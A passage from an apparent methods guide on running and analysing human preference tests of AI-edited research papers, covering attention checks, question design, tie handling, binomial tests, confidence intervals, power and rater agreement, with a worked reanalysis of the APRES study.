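Ordinary attention checks, such as "select 'disagree' for this item", catch people who aren't reading, but chatbots pass them. Speed is also a poor guide to chatbot use. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 64% of the 44 researchers who had seen chatbot answers in their own studies named unusually fast completion as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's data, suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for everyone else, though the difference was not significant. A minimum time per pair is still worth setting, because it catches people who skim.

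Organisers can build better checks from the task itself. They can show two identical versions to see whether a rater habitually picks one side, or scramble the paragraphs of one version so that a careful reader will choose the other. They can also repeat an earlier pair with the sides swapped to see whether the rater picks the same version again. One or two of these checks in a session of ten pairs are enough, and none of them should count towards the result.

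Requiring a short written reason slows careless clicking and gives the organisers something to inspect. In the study by Xu and Malkin, suspected chatbot answers to one open question had a median of 31 words and mentioned four themes, while other answers had 12 words and one theme. Asking raters to highlight the passage that decided their vote and explain it in a sentence leaves little room for pasted chatbot text. Zhao and colleagues collected reasons but summarised them as a word cloud, so readers can't connect a reason with a particular pair.

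### How the question fixes what the vote measures

Asking raters "Which version is of higher quality?" lets each of them decide what quality means. One may choose the revised version because it flows, and another may choose the original because it is more cautious, so the vote share mixes both standards in unknown proportions. Answers to narrower questions are easier to interpret, and each question suits different raters.

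| Question | What a vote for the revised version means | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version explains the work more clearly? | The editing made the text easier to follow | Researchers in the wider field |
| Which version makes the research look sounder? | The editing changed how convincing the same research seems | Specialists |
| Which version describes the work more accurately? | The editing removed mistakes or ambiguity | Authors, or specialists with the data and code |
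| Which version would you submit? | The improvements outweigh any harm | Authors, or experienced reviewers |

Asking raters which version reports sounder research helps detect problems with the revision. Editing doesn't change the experiments, so raters should mostly see no difference in soundness. If they favor the revised version, either the system has altered the content or better prose has made the same evidence look stronger.

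Raters can answer separate questions differently about the same revisions. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *XtraGPT*, asked three people to score AI revisions of passages from papers, from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria. The revisions by GPT-4o mini, an older model, averaged 3.81 for following the instruction and 3.04 for whether the judge would accept the revision. Judges also differed more on acceptance, with averages from 2.46 to 3.58, than on following the instruction, with averages from 3.72 to 3.87. They scored different numbers of papers, which may explain some of the variation between them.

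Worked examples also narrow the question, sometimes more than the organisers intend. A rater who has just read in the APRES guidelines that a short, direct sentence is better than a wordy one will probably reward concise editing. The result then partly measures how well the system follows the same advice.

### A list of questions from medicine

In the 1990s, medical editors faced the problem of judging a report separately from the research it describes. Goodman, Berlin and colleagues (1994), in *Manuscript Quality before and after Peer Review and Editing at Annals of Internal Medicine*, compared the submitted versions of 111 research manuscripts that the journal accepted with the versions after peer review and editing. Forty-four expert assessors, who did not know the aims or design of the study, scored the manuscripts from 1 to 5 on 34 items. Different people scored the two versions of each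 manuscript. The items concern the quality of the report, such as whether it states its limitations, and not the quality of the research.

Scores improved on 33 of the 34 items. The average item score rose by 0.23 points from 3.5 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), and the share of items scoring at least 3 rose by 7.3 percentage points from 75%. The largest gains were in the discussion of limitations, how far the authors generalised, the use of confidence intervals and the tone of the conclusions. Fletcher and Fletcher, co-authors of the study, note that the journal's editors considered these aspects especially important. Manuscripts that started in the weaker half gained two to three times as much as those in the stronger half, even after correction for the tendency of unusually low scores to rise on a second measurement.

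The gains come from the whole editorial process, in which authors could add analyses and answer reviewers, so they are not a benchmark for an AI system that only edits prose. In a more recent study with a similar approach, researchers compared the abstracts of 496 clinical trials submitted to the New England Journal of Medicine in 2022 with the published versions and found improvements in an average of 0.9 domains, according to HealthDay (2025).

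Scores on the individual items show which parts of a report tend to be weak. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, used a slightly longer version of the list at a Spanish medical journal. The table gives the 115 manuscripts' average scores at submission on some of the items.

| Part of the report | Items and average scores out of 5 |
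|---|---|
| Writing in general | Organisation 3.3, style 3.0, conciseness 2.8 |
| Introduction | Background 3.4, aims 3.2 |
| Methods | Eligibility criteria 3.0, study design 2.8 |
| Results | Clear reporting 2.9, effect size 2.2, confidence intervals 1.9 |
| Discussion | Strength and tone 2.2, generalising 2.1, limitations 1.8 |

The items that improved most at the Annals are among the weakest here. An AI system can soften a conclusion or spell out a limitation using what the paper already says, but it can't honestly add a confidence interval that nobody has calculated. Given their guidelines, the raters in APRES were mostly judging qualities like those in the top row, so their preference for the revised versions is weak evidence about the qualities in the bottom row.

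Scoring separate items also shows where a gain comes from. Cobo and colleagues found that adding a statistician to the reviewers raised a manuscript's total by 5.5 points, on a scale from 36 to 180. The largest gains, about half a point each, were in the description of quantitative methods and clear reporting. A preference test can do the same by turning three or four items into comparisons, such as "Which version states the limits of the study more clearly?", since thirty-four comparisons per pair would tire raters.

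### Forced choice, ties and strength of preference

In a *forced choice*, a rater must pick one version. Every vote favors one of the two, and raters can't use a middle option to avoid thinking. But a rater who sees no difference has to guess, and the result doesn't show how many guessed.

Adding a "no difference" option can show whether forced choice has created a preference. Ashkinaze and colleagues tried this after their main experiment because they worried that forced choice had created the preference for GPT-4's rewrites. In a pilot, 20 people made 15 comparisons each and could answer "No substantial difference". GPT-4 had written the rewrites either in a single step or by first criticising the sentence and then revising it.

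| How GPT-4 made the rewrite | Chose GPT-4's | Chose the Wikipedia editor's | No substantial difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 56% | 15% | 28% |
| Criticise, then revise | 61% | 25% | 15% |

People still preferred the model in the pilot, where 21% of answers were ties. The two methods had looked the same under the main experiment's forced choices, with 70% and 69% of choices, but people in the pilot saw no difference almost twice as often for the single-step rewrites, which were closer in wording to the editors' own. The pilot had only 20 participants, so its exact figures are rough.

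A third format records *strength of preference*, with answers such as "much better" and "slightly better". Unlike a plain vote, it records the size of the gap, but it brings back the problem with rating scales. It is best to report the strength answers beside the vote and not combine the two into a single score.

A two-step question lets the organisers report ties and still get a choice between the versions from every rater. Raters first choose between the two versions and "no noticeable difference". Those who see no difference then say which version they would pick if they had to.

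### What to fix before the first vote

Each of these choices can change the result, so the organisers should settle them before seeing any votes. *Preregistration* means depositing a dated plan in a public registry before collecting data.

The plan should name one main question. If a test has four questions with unrelated answers, and the editing affects none of them, the chance that at least one result reaches p < 0.05 is up to about 19%. An organiser who picks the main question afterwards can present that result as the finding. The report can still include the other questions as secondary results.

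A preference test also needs a stated sample size and a reason for it. Cobo and colleagues specified the total score as their main outcome and calculated that 100 manuscripts would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.55 standard deviations. They randomised 129 manuscripts but lost 14, so they repeated the analysis under two different assumptions about the missing manuscripts. A preference test needs a similar rule for papers that the AI system fails to finish and for raters who stop halfway.

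Exclusions need exact rules, such as dropping a rater who fails two checks. In the Wikipedia study, 57% of all choices favoured GPT-4's version as more fluent for rewrites made by criticising and then revising. The figure was 64% among participants who had answered all three training questions correctly, and 55% after removing the fastest quarter of participants. All three figures support the same conclusion, but an organiser who could choose the exclusion rule after seeing the results could gain seven percentage points.

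How ties are counted matters even more. In the first row of the pilot table, GPT-4's share is 79% if ties are left out, 70% if they are split evenly and 56% if they count against the model. The plan should choose one of these methods.

### A sample form

Suppose machine learning researchers each judge eight pairs, and each pair covers the introduction and one other section of a paper. Screens 3 to 6 below repeat for every pair.

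1. **Background.** The rater ticks the topics they could review and states their experience. The organisers use the answers to assign papers.
2. **Instructions.** "You will compare two versions of parts of several papers. Please read both in full and do not use AI tools." A practice pair shows how the buttons work, without saying which version is better.
3. **Reading and main question.** The two versions appear side by side as A and B. "Which version explains the research more clearly?" The answers are "A", "B" and "no noticeable difference". Anyone who sees no difference then answers: "If you had to choose, which would you pick?"
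4. **Reason.** "Highlight the passage that influenced you most, and say why in one sentence."
5. **Secondary questions.** "Which version states the limits of the study more clearly?" "Which version makes the research look sounder?" "Which would you submit?" Each has the same three answers.
6. **Recognition.** "Have you seen this paper before?"
7. **Accuracy, after the eighth pair.** The rater sees two of the pairs again. "Do the versions differ anywhere in what the researchers did, found or concluded? Highlight any passages that do."
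8. **Blinding guess.** The rater sees two other pairs, with their own votes. "An AI system edited one version. Which one, and how can you tell?" "Don't know" is an option.
9. **AI use and explanation.** "Did you use an AI tool for any part of this? Your answer will not affect your pay." The organisers then explain the purpose of the study.

Raters answer the main question before the narrower ones, so that the narrower ones don't influence what they look for. This resembles a compromise that Fletcher and Fletcher suggest for journal reviewers, who would first review a paper under broad guidelines and then go through a checklist. The order works fully only for the first pair, because after that raters know the narrower questions. Organisers who worry about this can give those questions to a different group.

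Raters answer the accuracy questions after their last vote, because someone hunting for altered claims reads differently from someone judging clarity. These questions come before the blinding guess, since a rater who has just learned that an AI system was involved may become suspicious of every change. They also use different pairs from the votes, because a line-by-line search could expose clues that the rater missed while voting. Each rater checks only two pairs, which can't replace a full fidelity check.

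Some raters who used AI will not admit it when asked. None of the 150 Prolific participants in Xu and Malkin's study admitted to using AI, not even those the researchers had flagged for copying and pasting.

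## Testing the result against chance

If the revised version wins more votes than the original, the organisers need to know how often a lead at least that large would occur if raters had no preference. For a small test, they can calculate this by hand.

### Counting the coin flips

In the earlier example, ten raters each judged a different pair, and eight chose the revised version. If raters have no preference, each vote is like the flip of a fair coin. Ten flips have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, all equally likely.

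Exactly eight of the ten votes can go to the revised version in 45 ways. When picking the two raters who chose the original, there are ten choices for the first and nine for the second, which makes 90, but this counts each pair twice. Nine votes for the revised version can happen in ten ways, because any one of the ten raters could be the exception. Ten votes can happen in only one way.

| Votes for the revised version | Number of orders | Probability |
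|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45 | 4.4% |
| 9 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 8 or more | 56 | 5.5% |

The usual test also counts the 56 orders in which the original wins eight or more times, because an eight-to-two split for the original would have been just as surprising. That makes 112 of the 1,024 orders, or 10.9%, which is the p-value given earlier as 0.11.

For n votes, of which k went to the more popular version, the same count is

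probability of k or more = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n. Twice this probability, capped at 1, is the p-value of the *exact binomial test*. It is exact because it counts the outcomes and does not approximate them with a bell curve. Statisticians often call it the *sign test* when the data come in pairs, because it uses only the direction of each difference and ignores the size.

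Software can do the counting for larger tests. In R, a free statistics program, binom.test(8, 10) returns the p-value and a confidence interval.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

A *two-sided* test counts lopsided results in both directions, and a *one-sided* test counts only those that favour the revised version. If eight of ten votes favour the revised version, the one-sided p-value is 0.055, half the two-sided value.

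A one-sided test halves the p-value when the revised version wins, but it is defensible only if the organisers chose it before seeing the votes and would treat a heavy loss for the revised version the same as no difference. Few organisers would, since it is important to know if a system makes papers worse. If they choose the direction of the test after seeing which version won, the false-positive rate can reach 10% instead of 5%.

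Doubling the one-sided p-value works only because fair coin flips are symmetric, as explained in the University of Minnesota's instructions for the sign test. If the test compares the result with another share, such as 60%, the two tails have different sizes.

With fewer than six pairs, even a unanimous result can't reach the usual cut-off of p < 0.05. Five wins out of five give p = 0.06 in a two-sided test. The table shows how many wins the revised version needs to reach the cut-off.

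| Pairs | Fewest wins with p < 0.05 | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 50 | 33 | 66% |
| 100 | 61 | 61% |
| 364 | 202 | 55% |

These figures assume that each vote is an independent coin flip. If the same people judge many pairs, or several people judge the same pair, the votes are partly dependent and the evidence is weaker.

### What rejecting 50% means

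A small p-value is evidence of some systematic tendency to choose one version. It doesn't show how strong the tendency is or where it comes from.

One of the oldest uses of the sign test illustrates both limits. In 1710 the Scottish physician John Arbuthnot found in London's birth records that more boys than girls had been born in each of the previous 82 years. If boys and girls were equally likely to outnumber each other in any year, the probability of boys doing so 82 times in a row would be 1 in 2⁸², or about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. Arbuthnot rightly concluded that chance could not explain the pattern, and credited divine providence. The mathematician Nicholas Bernoulli then showed that an 18 in 35 (51.4%) probability of each birth being a boy accounted for most of the variation in the records. The imbalance was small, but the p-value was tiny because each year had thousands of births.

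In a preference test, the p-value depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the preference. If the revised version wins 5,150 of 10,000 pairs, the p-value is about 0.003, but a 51.5% preference hardly matters to anyone deciding whether to use the system. If it wins seven of ten, the p-value is 0.34, even though the observed share is much larger. A real tendency to choose the revised version might come from its clearer prose, but it might also come from that version always appearing on the same side of the screen.

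A large p-value is also easy to misread. The test may have been too small, or the editing may have helped half the papers and harmed the other half. In the second case the true share is 50%, even though the editing could have made a big difference to every paper.

### Three ways to calculate an interval

Because the p-value doesn't give the size of a preference, every result also needs a confidence interval. Three methods of calculating one are common. In their formulas, n is the number of pairs, k is the number in which the rater preferred the revised version, and s is the observed share k/n. The formulas use 1.96 because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

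The *Wald interval* is the one in most introductory textbooks:

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

The *Wilson interval* uses the same bell curve but asks which true shares would make the observed result unsurprising. This gives

[k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(n × s(1 − s) + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84)

For eight wins in ten, the square root is √(1.6 + 0.96) = 1.6, so the interval is (9.92 ± 3.14) / 13.84, or 49.0% to 94.3%.

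The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, often called the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution directly, without a bell-curve approximation. Its lower end is the true share at which k or more wins would happen 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the true share at which k or fewer wins would happen 2.5% of the time. It has no short formula, but R's `binom.test` calculates it.

| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
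|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55.2% to 104.8% | 49.0% to 94.3% | 44.4% to 97.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% | 69.2% to 100% |
| 287 of 364 | 74.7% to 83.0% | 74.4% to 82.7% | 74.3% to 82.9% |

The Wald interval fails badly in the first two rows. For eight wins in ten, it runs past 100% and excludes 50%, although the exact test gives p = 0.11. For ten wins in ten, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that ten pairs leave no uncertainty.

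The standard measure of an interval method is its *coverage*, which is how often its intervals contain the true value. With ten pairs and a true share of 50%, the Wald interval misses the true share whenever the split is eight to two or more lopsided. That happens 11% of the time, so the coverage is only 89%.

More data don't reliably fix this. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates the coverage for many sample sizes. With a true share of 50%, the Wald interval covers it 95.1% of the time for 17 pairs, 90.4% for 18 and 91.9% for 40. The coverage varies like this because wins come in whole numbers, so adding one pair can make the interval from a fairly common split miss the true share. Many textbooks say the formula is safe when the expected numbers of wins and losses are both at least five, or ten. With 40 pairs and a true share of 50%,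 both numbers are 20, and the coverage is still too low.

The problem is worst for shares near 0% or 100%. If the true share is 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 observations but 79.2% with 592. Few preference tests produce shares that extreme, but organisers may use the same formula for rare events, such as the share of revisions that change a reported number.

The Wilson interval's coverage stays fairly close to 95% except in narrow bands near the two extremes, where it can drop to about 84%. The Clopper–Pearson interval never covers less than 95%, but only by being wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson, or a similar method called the Jeffreys interval, for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they suggest the Agresti–Coull shortcut, which adds two wins and two losses to the data and then uses the Wald formula. In a comment published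 with the article, Agresti and Coull say they prefer Wilson for practical work and their own shortcut for teaching beginners.

One advantage of the Clopper–Pearson interval for a preference test is that it excludes 50% exactly when the two-sided p-value of the exact test is below 0.05, so the two can't contradict each other. With hundreds of pairs, the choice of method makes little difference. For the APRES result in the bottom row of the table, the three methods differ by less than half a percentage point.

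### Vote share and majority share

An interval describes one particular share, and a study with several raters per pair has two of them. The majority share is usually further from 50% than the vote share, because a majority vote smooths out individual disagreement. Suppose every vote on every pair independently has the same chance s of going to the revised version. With three raters, the chance that at least two choose it is

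s³ + 3s²(1 − s) = 3s² − 2s³

The gap grows with the number of raters.

| Chance that one vote goes to the revised version | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 75% | 84.4% | 89.6% | 95.1% |

An organiser could therefore raise the headline figure from 60% to 73% by hiring nine raters per pair instead of one, without changing the revised papers. A majority share from three raters also can't be meaningfully compared with one from five.

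The vote share and the majority share can fall on opposite sides of 50%. For example, with 100 pairs and three raters per pair, all three raters might choose the revised version in 40 pairs, and only one might choose it in each of the other 60. The revised version would then get 180 of the 300 votes, a vote share of 60%, but its majority share would be 40%. This could happen if revision clearly improved 40 papers and made the other 60 slightly worse.

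Organisers should report both the vote share and the majority share. The vote share estimates how likely one reader is to prefer the revised version of a paper, while the majority share estimates what proportion of papers a small panel would judge improved. The majority share is convenient for testing against chance because it yields one result per paper. With an odd number of raters and no ties, its expected value is also 50% if every vote is a fair coin flip.

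In the abstract of their paper, Zhao and colleagues say that expert evaluators preferred the revised papers "79% of the time". That is the majority share, and a reader could easily take it for the chance that one expert prefers the revision. The table of votes gives the latter:

(174 × 3 + 113 × 2 + 65 × 1) / (364 × 3) = 813 / 1,092 = 74.5%

If each vote independently had a 74.5% chance of going to the revised version, that version would win the majority on about 84% of papers. It won the majority on 79%, so votes on the same paper evidently agree more often than independent votes would, and each extra rater adds less information.

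### Recalculating the APRES result

The majority chose the revised version for 287 of 364 papers, or 78.8%. If both versions were equally likely to be chosen, the expected count would be 182, with a standard deviation of √364 / 2 = 9.5, so the result is 11 standard deviations above that. The exact two-sided p-value is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁹, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the proportion is 74.3% to 82.9%.

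The p-value is consistent with the published claim that it is below 10⁻²². The interval differs from the published one, which runs from 70.1% to 79.0%. An interval for a share of 78.8% should have that share near its middle, but the published interval has it almost at the upper end.

The published interval looks like one for the vote share, calculated as though there had been one vote per paper. Its midpoint is 74.55%, very close to the vote share of 74.5%. The Wald formula with that share and a sample of 364 gives 70.0% to 78.9%, within about a tenth of a point of the published figures at both ends. With all 1,092 votes as the sample, it would give a narrower range of 71.9% to 77.0%.

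The p-value can't come from that calculation. Of the 364 papers, 74.5% is 271, and 271 wins in 364 give p = 3 × 10⁻²¹, which is above the published limit of 10⁻²². Most likely, the p-value describes the majority share and the interval describes the vote share. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they calculated either.

Every interval lies far above 50%, so all of these versions support the conclusion that raters weren't choosing at random. A share this large would be hard to attribute to chance even in a much smaller test, since 24 wins in 30 pairs give p = 0.001. The discrepancy matters more to a reader who wants to know how large the preference is or to compare APRES with another system. The interval for the share in the abstract is 74% to 83%.

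### Ties in a small test

The human check in *LLM-REVal* illustrates both ties and small samples, although it compares AI-written papers with human-written ones rather than revisions with originals. In the main experiment, AI judges scored 100 human-written ICLR papers and 100 AI-written papers on matching topics, and favoured the AI-written ones. To see whether people agreed, the researchers took the 15 matched pairs in which the scores most favoured the AI-written paper, by about 0.8 points on average. Two people judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper, and could answer "tie".

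The judges chose the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. With 30 judgements, that must be 17 and 10, which leaves three ties. The usual sign test drops the ties and compares 17 of 27 with an even split, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25. The 95% Wilson interval for the human-written papers' share is 44% to 78%, so the result doesn't show that people prefer them. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the 30 judgements cover only 15 pairs and judgements of the same pair may not be independent.

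The test was unlikely to detect a modest preference. With 27 untied votes, one side needs at least 20 to reach p < 0.05. If people actually preferred the human-written papers 60% of the time, a test of this size would detect it only about 10% of the time.

However, *LLM-REVal* claims only that people do not share the AI judges' preference. To test this, the human votes should be compared with the AI judges' votes, which favoured the AI-written paper in all 15 pairs, rather than with 50%. People chose the AI-written paper in 10 of 27 untied votes, with an interval of 22% to 56%, so they clearly disagreed with the AI judges on these pairs. But the researchers picked the pairs with the most extreme scores, which are partly due to luck. A second round of AI scoring would probably have shown smaller gaps too, so the check probably overstates the disagreement.

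Whether to drop ties depends on the question. Most textbooks and statistical packages recommend it, but Dey, Manjourides and Randles (2019), in *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests*, argue that it is the wrong choice in most applications. In their main example, a drug raised the heart rate of 15 patients, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in two. Dropping the unchanged patients gives p = 0.0075, whether there are two, 12 or 1,000 of them. If the question is whether the typical patient's heart rate changes, patients with no change are evidence that it doesn't. A test that counts them this way gives p = 0.02 with two unchanged patients and p = 0.57 with 12.

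In a preference comparison, dropping ties tests whether raters who see a difference prefer the revised version, while keeping them tests whether more than half of all raters prefer it. For the human check in *LLM-REVal*, a simple version of the second test, which Dey and colleagues credit to Fong, Kwan, Lam and Lam, raises the p-value from 0.25 to 0.41.

When ties are common, the p-value can change greatly depending on whether they are counted. In the main experiment in *LLM-REVal*, the AI judge GPT-5.5 scored the AI-written paper higher in 47 of the 100 pairs and the human-written paper higher in 19, and tied the other 34. Without the ties, 47 of 66 gives p < 0.001. With them, the p-value is 0.76, because 47 out of 100 is not a majority. Both results are correct, because GPT-5.5 favoured AI-written papers much more often than human-written ones but did not favour them in most pairs.

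The second question is often more useful for testing AI editing, because a revision that most raters can't tell from the original is hardly worth the risk of new errors. Organisers should print the three counts so that readers can run either test. If several raters judge each pair, the plan also needs a rule for pairs without a majority, such as when three raters split between the original, the revision and "no difference". The simplest rule is to count such a pair as a tie.

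### How many pairs a test needs

*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a preference of a given size, usually meaning that it will give p < 0.05. Researchers often aim for 80%. The approximate number of pairs for a two-sided test, if the true share is s, is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(s(1 − s))]² / (s − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 cut-off and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 90% power, the 0.84 becomes 1.28. For a true share of 60%, the top of the fraction is (0.98 + 0.41)² = 1.94 and the bottom is 0.01, which gives 194 pairs.

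| True share for the revised version | Pairs for 80% power | Pairs for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 75% | 29 | 38 |

Halving the true majority share's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect a preference. The 364 papers in APRES were enough to detect a true majority share of about 57% with 80% power, so the study was large for the effect it found.

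The formula relies on a bell curve, so it can be off for small tests. With 29 pairs and a true share of 75%, the exact test has a power of only 71%, because it requires 21 wins. With 30 pairs it still requires 21 wins, and the power is 80%. Organisers planning a test with fewer than about 100 pairs should calculate the exact power for several sample sizes and choose one with some margin.

The share to put into the formula is the smallest preference that would matter, even if the organisers hope for a larger one. A team that expects 75% and recruits for 29 pairs will probably fail to detect a true preference of 60%, and may then wrongly report that the editing made no difference.

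Adding raters to each pair reduces the number of papers needed but increases the total number of votes. If each vote has an independent 60% chance of going to the revised version, a majority of three raters will prefer the revision 64.8% of the time. About 88 pairs are then enough, instead of 194 with one rater each, but they take 264 votes. One rater per pair is more efficient if reading time is the main constraint, but more raters may be worth it if suitable papers are scarce or the AI system is expensive to run. Real votes on the same paper are not independent, so the reduction in papers is smaller in practice.

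### Testing against a margin above 50%

Beating 50% is a low bar for a system that costs money and may introduce errors. Organisers can instead name the smallest share that would justify using it, called a *margin*, and test whether the true share is higher. The null hypothesis is then that the true share equals the margin, m, and the probability of exactly i wins is

C(n, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Adding this up from k to n gives the p-value. The test is one-sided because the organisers only want to know whether the share exceeds the margin. To match a 95% confidence interval, the cut-off should be 0.025.

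| Margin | One-sided p-value for 287 of 364 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 70% | 0.0001 |
| 75% | 0.049 |

APRES therefore clears a margin of 70% easily but not one of 75%. The interval shows this without a second test, because its lower end is 74.3%. It is worth printing because readers can use it to apply any margin.

Researchers have to choose the margin before collecting votes, because someone who knows the result can always pick an impressive-looking margin just below it. Testing against a margin also requires more pairs. Showing that a true share of 70% exceeds 60%, with 80% power, takes about 182 pairs, compared with 47 to show that it exceeds 50%.

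### Several questions and subgroups

The simplest protection against false alarms in a study with several questions is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With four questions, each p-value must be at or below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the answers are related.

The *Holm method* gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 4, the next smallest with 0.05 / 3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose the four questions give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni, which compares every p-value with 0.0125. The second is also significant under Holm, because 0.015 is below 0.0167, but the third is not, because 0.03 is above 0.025.

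Either correction requires more pairs. Detecting a true share of 60% takes about 276 pairs at a cut-off of 0.0125, compared with about 194 at 0.05. Organisers who named one main question in their plan can test it at 0.05 without the extra pairs.

Subgroup tests need the same correction. Even when the result is significant in one subgroup and not in another, the subgroups may not differ. Suppose the revised version wins 42 of 60 borderline papers (70%, p = 0.003) and 36 of 60 clearly accepted ones (60%, p = 0.16). A direct test of the difference between those shares gives p = 0.25, so these results don't establish that editing helps borderline papers more.

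Comparing two groups of papers with each other takes far more papers than testing one group against chance. A test needs about 356 pairs in each group to detect a true difference between preference rates of 60% and 70% with 80% power. Zhao and colleagues expected editing to help borderline papers more than clear rejects, but their 364 pairs in total would have been too few to detect a difference of that size between the two groups.

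## Allowing for several raters and many papers

The exact binomial test assumes that votes are independent. In most preference tests they aren't, because several raters vote on the same paper and each rater votes on many papers. Neither kind of grouping changes the vote share, but both make it less certain than it would be with the same number of independent votes.

### Votes on the same paper

Suppose an original has a confusing introduction and the AI system fixes it. All three raters will probably notice, so after two votes for the revised version, the third is easy to predict and adds less information than a vote on a new paper would.

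In APRES, for example, the revised version won 74.5% of the 1,092 votes. If the votes had been independent, each with a 74.5% chance of favoring the revision, the 364 papers would have split roughly as in the last column.

| Raters (of three) who chose the revised version | Papers observed | Papers expected if votes were independent |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 174 | 150 |
| Two | 113 | 155 |
| One | 65 | 53 |
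| None | 12 | 6 |

Panels voted unanimously, whether for the revision or the original, more often than independent votes would produce. A chi-squared test comparing the observed counts with those expected from independent votes gives p = 0.000008. The raters were therefore responding partly to something about each paper, and the editing helped some papers more than others.

### Measuring the agreement with Fleiss' kappa

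*Fleiss' kappa* measures how much more often raters agree than they would if their votes did not depend on the paper. The calculation for APRES takes three steps and counts any vote that did not go to the revised version as a vote for the original.

**Observed agreement.** Three raters form three couples. On the 186 papers with a unanimous panel, all three couples agree. On the 178 with a split panel, one couple in three agrees. The average is

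(186 × 1 + 178 × 1/3) / 364 = 67.4%

Two unrelated votes both go to the revised version with probability 0.745² and both go to the original with probability 0.255², so they agree by chance 62.0% of the time.

**Kappa.** The observed agreement exceeds chance by 5.4 percentage points, and the most it could have exceeded chance by is 38.0 points:

kappa = (0.674 − 0.620) / (1 − 0.620) = 0.14

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. When most votes go to one option, chance agreement is already high, so kappa can be low even if raters usually agree. If raters agree 80% of the time, kappa is 0.60 when the votes split evenly between the two versions, 0.47 when one version gets 75% of them, and 0.13 when it gets 87%. The kappa for APRES is in the range that Landis and Koch (1977) labelled "slight" agreement, up to 0.20 on their widely used scale, but that doesn't mean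 the raters were careless.

Kappa measures how much raters agree about individual papers beyond chance, so it can be low even when they clearly prefer the revised versions overall. If revision improved every paper by the same amount, so that each had exactly a 74.5% chance of winning any vote, kappa would be zero because raters would have no reason to agree on which papers improved most. A low kappa can therefore mean that raters voted carelessly or that the editing helped all the papers about equally. The repeated pairs and scrambled versions used as attention checks help distinguish these explanations.

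### Widening the interval

Kappa gives the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate. With m votes per paper,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × kappa

For APRES the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.143 = 1.286, so its 1,092 votes carry as much information as about 1,092 / 1.286 = 849 independent ones. If raters had always agreed, the design effect would be 3, and the three votes on each paper would have carried only as much information as one.

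The standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate over many repeated studies) grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect, from 1.32 to 1.50 percentage points. Allowing for the grouping of votes by paper therefore widens the 95% confidence interval for the vote share only slightly, from 71.9%–77.0% to 71.5%–77.4%. The published interval is wider than it needs to be because it seems to count only one vote per paper, which amounts to assuming that the three raters always agreed.

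Organisers who have the votes in a spreadsheet can get the same answer without kappa. They calculate the revised version's share of the votes for each paper (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1), take the standard deviation of the 364 shares, and divide it by √364.

### Why the majority share was 79% and not 84%

If votes were independent, a 74.5% vote share would have given the revised version a majority on 84% of papers, as calculated earlier, or about 305 of the 364. The revised version won a majority on 287.

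Differences between papers explain most of the gap. If the revised version has a 91% chance of winning each vote for half the papers and a 58% chance for the other half, the average is still 74.5%. The majority of a three-person panel would prefer the revised version 98% of the time for papers in the first half and 62% of the time for papers in the second, so the overall majority share is 80%. The panel's chance of preferring the revision rises more slowly as the chance per vote nears 100%, so raising a paper from 74.5% to 91% adds 14 points to its chance of winning the panel, while lowering another by the same amount takes away 22.

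The remaining difference between 80% and the observed 79% could easily be due to chance, because a majority share based on 364 papers has a standard error of about two points.

### Papers where the original won

An average of 74.5% could come from an editor that helps every paper a little or from one that helps most papers and harms some. In 77 of the 364 pairs (21%), most raters preferred the original. Some of those results are due to chance, because most of a panel of three can easily prefer the original even when the revision is better. Estimating how many requires an assumption about how papers differ.

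A common choice is the *beta-binomial model*. It assumes that each paper has its own long-run share, the percentage of a very large panel that would choose the revised version. These shares follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and the three votes on a paper are independent draws at that paper's share. Matching the APRES average and kappa gives a beta distribution with parameters 4.46 and 1.53, which puts about 9% of papers below a 50% share. Under this model, a large panel would prefer the original for about 34 of the 364 papers, fewer than half of the 77.

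The same model estimates the long-run share of raters who would choose a paper's revised version, given how its three raters voted. Where only one of the three chose the revision, the estimate is 61%, so a large panel would more likely than not prefer it. Even for the 12 papers where all three rejected the revision, the estimate is 50%. Three votes provide little evidence about one paper, so the model relies heavily on the results for the other 363.

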